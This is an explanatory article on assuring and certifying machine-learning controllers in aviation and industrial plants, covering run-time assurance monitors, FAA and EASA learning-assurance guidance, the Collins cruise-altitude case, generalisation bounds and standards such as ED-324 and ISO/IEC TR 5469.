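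Older aircraft are harder to fit with Auto GCAS. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reports that none of Taiwan's 139 F-16Vs, which are upgraded older aircraft, had the system when Taiwan lost one off its east coast in January 2026. Their flight controls are partly analogue. In July, the United States released new flight-control software for testing, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (自由時報, 2026).

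### Learned pilots and learned plant control

Machine-learning agents have flown the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft, since December 2022. In September 2023, an agent flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. In April 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA reported that the teams had made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

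Twenty-one flights provide little evidence about reliability. Even if the policy had stayed the same, 21 flights without a failure would only show that it fails on fewer than about 13% of flights, and this software kept changing. No one had shown that the agents were safe, so the flights were acceptable only because people could take over.

Google and DeepMind announced in 2018 that a neural network system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it chose settings that it predicted would save energy within the safety limits, and the local control system checked them before using them. Operators could switch back to conventional rules at any time. The average energy saving was about 30%. The developers had limited the system to a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting that this would reduce the savings. The narrower range also keeps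 the demand rate down. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of 9% and 13% in later trials at two commercial sites.

A reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022, and the plant's owner adopted it for regular use in 2023. An assessor of such a plant would want to compare the yearly number of trips before and after the change, because energy savings and days of successful operation don't show whether the new policy relies on the trip more than the old one did.

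### How run-time assurance fails

Sometimes the backup has no safe state to reach. If the water tank supplies cooling water to a reactor, closing its valve prevents an overflow but may later leave the reactor without cooling. Backups for different hazards can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter a forbidden area. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft avoids the ground but may still enter the area.

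The trip is also weaker if it shares equipment with the controller. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 7 m once in 50 years. If the controller and the trip both use it, each such fault can cause an overflow, however reliable the rest of the trip is. If the trip has its own sensor and fails one time in a hundred, the same fault causes an overflow only once in 5,000 years. Similarly, a former F-16 instructor says in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS might not have saved the pilot of Taiwan's lost aircraft, because it cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed.

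A monitor also can't protect against hazards it doesn't measure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters for self-driving vehicles mainly check for collisions, road boundaries and a feasible next manoeuvre. A vehicle can pass all these checks and still use so much of its budget that it can't finish its mission, which would be a safety problem for an ambulance. Strong optimisation makes such problems more likely, just as it does when a requirement omits a limit.

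Frequent interventions can also wear out the valve if the policy reopens it each time the monitor closes it. ASTM advises designers to prevent this rapid switching. One way is to keep the valve closed until the reading falls below 8 m. If a worn valve takes 3 seconds to close, the level can reach almost 9.2 m even though the monitor works as designed. The monitor could also time each closure and raise an alarm when the valve takes longer than 2 seconds.

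## Presenting the case to a regulator

An applicant with proofs, test results and monitors still has to persuade an authority that this evidence is sufficient. For conventional software, DO-178C lists the objectives, so both sides know in advance what the authority expects. For a learned policy, they usually have to agree on the objectives first. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

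Of the two main aviation authorities, EASA wrote guidance before approving anything, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects and write general rules later. The FAA began serious work on the subject in June 2022, when it hired a dedicated chief scientific adviser, according to Pham (2024) in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*.

### The Collins cruise-level function

The best-documented FAA project concerns a function from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The most economical altitude depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the wind, and it usually rises as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, explain that the company used a compact neural network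 instead.

Collins chose the function because it only gives advice, which the pilot can ignore, and is therefore level D. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel the goal was to test the certification path, not to offer a new capability.

Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the network's design, its purpose and the conditions in which it is meant to operate
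- the training data, how the company collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The two sides then worked together for more than a year and produced an approved *issue paper*, a document in which the FAA records a novel certification question and the agreed answer. This one sets out how such evidence can show that the network complies with the regulations. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. The network had to meet level D in full, even though it was a small part of a larger system. Ford says that Collins freezes the model after verification.

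The issue paper approves a way of showing compliance, but not the use of the function on a particular aircraft. The precedent also comes from a fairly easy case. At level D, DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or tracing from source code to low-level requirements, neither of which a network can usefully provide. Collins could also presumably use an existing conventional algorithm to calculate the right altitude for any flight condition and compare it with the network's output, whereas a team whose network recognises runways has no such algorithm.

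### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls the new kind of evidence *learning assurance*. It means planned, systematic work to show that the team has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, so that the model meets its requirements, works on new inputs and tolerates small disturbances. When the idea was new, EASA argued, as quoted in Aviation Today (2021), that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning, and that the main difficulty is to guarantee that training on samples carries over to operational data not used in training.

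Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from system requirements to code, and the right side goes up from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. For a learned model, EASA and the standards committees add a second V, which makes a W:

| Stage | What the team does | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Down: requirements | States the model's required performance and operational domain | The requirements follow from the system's function and hazards |
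| Down: data | Collects and labels data, and divides them into training, validation and test sets | The data are correct, complete and representative |
| Bottom: training | Chooses and trains the model | Records let someone trace how this exact version arose |
| Up: model verification | Tests the trained model on independent data | The model performs well enough, including on new inputs |
| Down: implementation | Converts the model to code for the aircraft's computer | The conversion has not degraded the model |
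| Up: integration | Tests the code in the system | The system meets its original requirements |

At the middle peak of the W, the team has a verified model but no flight software. If the model fails there, the team goes back to the data or the training. A fault that appears only on the second V comes from the conversion or the hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the usual tests of separate software and hardware items can't show whether the installed model still performs like the trained one, so the team has to compare them after integration. In their project, EASA and Daedalean (2021), a company developing visual landing guidance, likewise treated preserving performance guarantees as a fundamental requirement.

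The FAA has also studied the W-shaped process. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the FAA and Daedalean assessed it on a network that guides small aircraft to a runway. In flight tests, the network also identified runways that were not in its training data.

Learning assurance doesn't normally require applicants to qualify the training software. EASA wants applicants to identify it, and to qualify it only if they claim credit for it, for example by arguing that the training process reliably produces safe models. EASA prefers that applicants rely on the software as little as possible.

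### Showing that a model works on new inputs

One of EASA's objectives calls for a *generalisation bound*, a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the ones measured. The simplest comes from testing. If the team runs a frozen model on n independent cases drawn from service conditions, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3/(2n))

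The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which comes from the 5% chance of being wrong. With 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. The team would need 1.5 million cases to reduce it to 0.1 points. A model that makes no errors on the test cases has a smaller margin, given by the earlier bound of 3/n.

This formula needs test data that played no part in training. Another bound works with the training data themselves, but it has to allow for every model that training could have chosen. If there are M possible models, the margin becomes

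√((ln M + 3)/(2n))

A small network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has M = 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln M is about 22,000. Even with a million training cases, the margin is more than 10 percentage points, which is too wide for a safety-critical system. More refined measures of a model's complexity can give smaller margins, but the width of this one is a good reason to prefer untouched test data or a proof.

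A November 2025 talk hosted by the engineering software company MathWorks (2025) describes such a proof for an avionics function. The team divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, they generate more data and divide the region further.

Suppose a cruise-altitude network is allowed an error of at most 300 feet, and its error at the centre of one region is 100 feet. A verifier shows that the network's answer changes by at most 150 feet between the centre and any other point in the region, and the team knows that the correct answer also changes by at most 150 feet. The error could then reach 100 + 150 + 150 = 400 feet, so the proof fails. If the team makes the regions half as wide, each change falls to about 75 feet and the largest possible error to about 250 feet, provided the error at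 the new centres is no larger than 100 feet. The team can calculate these limits because it knows how fast the correct answer can change. Kirov (2026), in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, expects formal methods to play a large role in deploying machine learning on aircraft.

### What the guidance covers so far

Authorities have not yet opened a general route to certification for the policies that most need it. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's AI programme manager as saying that EASA will not at first accept applications with learned components at level A or B. EASA also limits applications to offline *supervised learning*, which trains a model before use on examples with known answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025.

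The industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has similar limits. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers supervised models up to level C and does not allow them to keep learning in service. If the hazard analysis gives a higher level, the applicant can't use the standard. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

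ED-324 has not been published. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed it among the standards under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the committee's work, now gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024, not binding | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
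| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Detailed specifications for supervised and unsupervised learning |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Proposed in June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due December 2026 | Offline supervised learning at levels C and D |
| Gap analysis of ED-324 for reinforcement learning | Draft, due June 2027 | What the standard would need to add |

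EASA can already apply its concept paper to a particular project through a *certification review item*, which works much like an FAA issue paper. The binding rules will take longer. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that a second proposal will apply the general framework to each area of aviation and that EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning.

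EASA (2026) took comments on the proposed Issue 03 until 12 August. According to a summary of its opening chapters on the blog mefby, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), learning assurance now covers the correctness, completeness and representativeness of "training data, scenarios or knowledge base". A reinforcement-learning policy has no labelled examples, so training scenarios are the natural substitute.

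For the water tank, this would mean showing that the simulated fills start from the full range of levels and include slow valves and faulty readings. A dataset in which fills always start at whole metres would be unrepresentative. The reward takes the place of the labels, so the team also has to justify it against the hazard analysis. New scenarios from the same simulator can test the policy but not the simulator, so the team must compare the simulator with the real tank separately.

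mefby also describes a proposed *net safety benefit*. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The difficulty is that the applicant has to predict the benefit before the system enters service. If the prediction is too optimistic, the system gets less scrutiny than it needs.

Some applicants may be able to use reinforcement learning and still stay within the letter of the limits that exclude it. A team could train a policy by reinforcement learning, record its commands as a table and train a second network to reproduce the table. That last step is offline supervised learning, as it was for the ACAS Xu networks, which learned to reproduce an optimised table that no person wrote. Any fault in the table would count as a correct answer during training and testing, so an authority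 should ask how the table was produced.

### Judging the model or the process

The FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the model that is actually deployed. It has proposed six characteristics on which applicants would set requirements and present evidence. Suppose the tank gets a camera and a network that estimates the level from its pictures:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement for the tank |
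|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Within 2 cm on the recorded pictures |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational domain | A dirty lens never produces a low reading |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | 3 cm on average for new pictures |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the outputs are | 95% of estimates within 6 cm |
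| Sensitivity | How much a small input change alters the output | Slightly different lighting changes the estimate by less than 1 cm |
| Data completeness | The data cover all valid inputs | Pictures of every level from 0 to 9 m, by day and by night |

The best argument for the FAA's position is that a team can follow every step of a process and still produce a bad model. The network described earlier, which opened the valve at a reading of 12 m, could have had spotless training records. Someone has to examine the network itself to find this fault. The FAA's definition of behaviour explicitly includes inputs outside the operational domain. Because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, good records are also weaker evidence of what it will do than they would be for conventional code.

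EASA's position is strongest where the test data contain the same mistake as the training data. Suppose the engineers label the tank pictures using a gauge that reads 10 cm too low. The network learns this error and still passes its tests, because the test pictures are labelled using the same gauge. A controller that closes the valve at an estimated 8.4 m then closes it at a true level of 8.5 m, and the water can reach almost 9.1 m. Testing on those data would not reveal the error, but the gauge's calibration record might.

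In practice, the two positions are closer than they sound. The FAA's sixth characteristic is about data, while EASA focuses on the frozen model and wants to minimise reliance on the training environment. Both require a defined operational domain and evidence from the deployed system. Both also accept the list of problems that led to the draft standard, one of which is that existing methods were not designed for behaviour specified by data. They still disagree about how much weight a prescribed development process should carry.

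EASA's exemption for tools whose output is fully verified applies to tools that organisations use in their work. EASA's statement that behaviour can't be separated from data and learning applies to models that perform the function themselves. A language model that writes the tank's control program is a tool, so the team can concentrate on verifying the program. A neural network that controls the tank is part of the product, so its data and training come under learning assurance, even if it closes the valve at the same level as the program.

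That difference is reasonable for a network that interprets pictures, because nobody can write a full specification of what it should see. It is harder to justify for a single-input network that a verifier has checked over the sensor's whole range. A decision tree extracted from a trained network is somewhere in between, and the applicant would be wise to settle its status with the authority before doing the work.

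If the authorities disagree, everything may have to be certified twice, which would be expensive. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They recommend running joint pilot projects and using the existing US-EU safety agreement. The US industry association AIA also wants regulators to recognise each other's safety findings.

### Research towards level A

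There is no agreed guidance for learned components at levels A and B, but the FAA is funding research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final FAA report from June 2026, reviews verification methods and says it is still uncertain how to certify such systems confidently. The research ended in September 2024, so it doesn't cover the newest tools.

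*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report that GE researchers prepared for the FAA, attempts a case at the highest level. It uses the *Overarching Properties*, which let an applicant argue directly for three conclusions instead of completing a fixed list of activities:

1. *Intent*: the specified behaviour is what people actually need.
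2. *Correctness*: the system behaves as specified under all foreseeable conditions.
3. *Innocuity*: anything in the system beyond the specified behaviour does no unacceptable harm.

For the tank, intent covers the choice of the 9 m limit and the need to keep the pump from running dry. Correctness covers the proofs about the network and the closed loop. Innocuity is the hardest to show for a network, because nobody can identify which parts of it the requirements don't call for. Cofer (2023), of Collins, also asks how to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. The team can check every command from a small controller over the full sensor range, but no comparable check exists for a camera network.

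### Industrial plants and machinery

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains very little about AI. Its software part recommends techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL) and advises against "artificial intelligence fault correction" at SIL 2 and above. That entry covers systems that use AI to work out a response to faults during operation. It doesn't ban a policy that engineers trained and froze beforehand, but the standard offers no methods for assuring one.

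ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, partly fills this gap. The two standards bodies published it in January 2024 as a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function:

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the safety-related system | A network decides when the safety trip closes the valve |
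| B | Only in development | A language model writes the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it | A learned controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside, and separated so that it has no effect | A program forecasts next month's water use |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I and, with additional methods, for Class II. No adequate methods are known for Class III. A readable program for the tank, whoever wrote it, seems to belong in Class I. The small tank network probably belongs in Class II, because engineers can't trace its weights to requirements but can prove what it outputs. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a follow-up still in draft in 2025, is meant to turn this approach into requirements.

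From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. That clearly includes a model that keeps learning in the factory. The wording is less clear about a model that learned during development and is now frozen, so a manufacturer should ask the assessment body early.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document advises plant operators on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, but gives no route to certification. It warns against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems. A language model that writes a control program for engineers to verify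 and freeze makes no decisions in the running plant, but operators must still protect the files it can access.

### When an approved model changes

An approval covers one version in one environment. Under EASA's guidance, any change to the computer or software that runs the model requires an *impact analysis*, which determines which objectives the applicant has to meet again. For the tank, such an analysis might look like this:

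| Change | What still holds | What the team has to renew |
|---|---|---|
| The language model that wrote the program gets an update, but the program stays the same | Everything | Nothing |
| The same network runs on a new processor | The data, the requirements and proofs in exact arithmetic | Timing, rounding limits and tests on the processor |
| The team retrains the network | The hazard analysis, the requirements and the plant model | Every proof and test of the network, and checks on any new data |
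| The inflow can now reach 0.25 m/s | Proofs about the commands alone | The closed-loop proof, which fails, and then the threshold |

The last row involves no change to the software. The approval depended on an assumption about the plant, so someone has to tell the assessor when that assumption stops being true.

Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that retraining a model on new operational data may improve it but raise new certification questions. For equipment approved under a technical standard order, as in the Collins case, US rules let the manufacturer make minor changes without further approval. A change is major if it requires a substantially complete new investigation, and the manufacturer must then reapply under a new model number. Retraining a network would often seem to be a major change, at least until there is an agreed shorter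 check.

The Machinery Regulation has a comparable rule. Someone who modifies a machine, physically or digitally, in a way the manufacturer did not plan takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protection. A plant owner who retrains a supplier's model could therefore become responsible for the machine's conformity.

Jean-Guillaume Durand, whose runway-detection work appeared earlier, now works at the air-taxi company Joby Aviation. He told the panel covered by Evans that there may be a "sweet spot" between static models and models that learn in service, where developers would update a trained model periodically without repeating the whole certification. Regulators and industry have not yet defined how to do this.

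The authority could approve the update procedure along with the first model. The procedure would fix the requirements, the verifier and its version, the number of submissions, and the rules for drawing new secret tests. This works well for a controller with few inputs, because a tool can repeat its proofs in minutes. If the safety argument relies on a verified monitor instead, the procedure must also limit how often each new version may trigger it.
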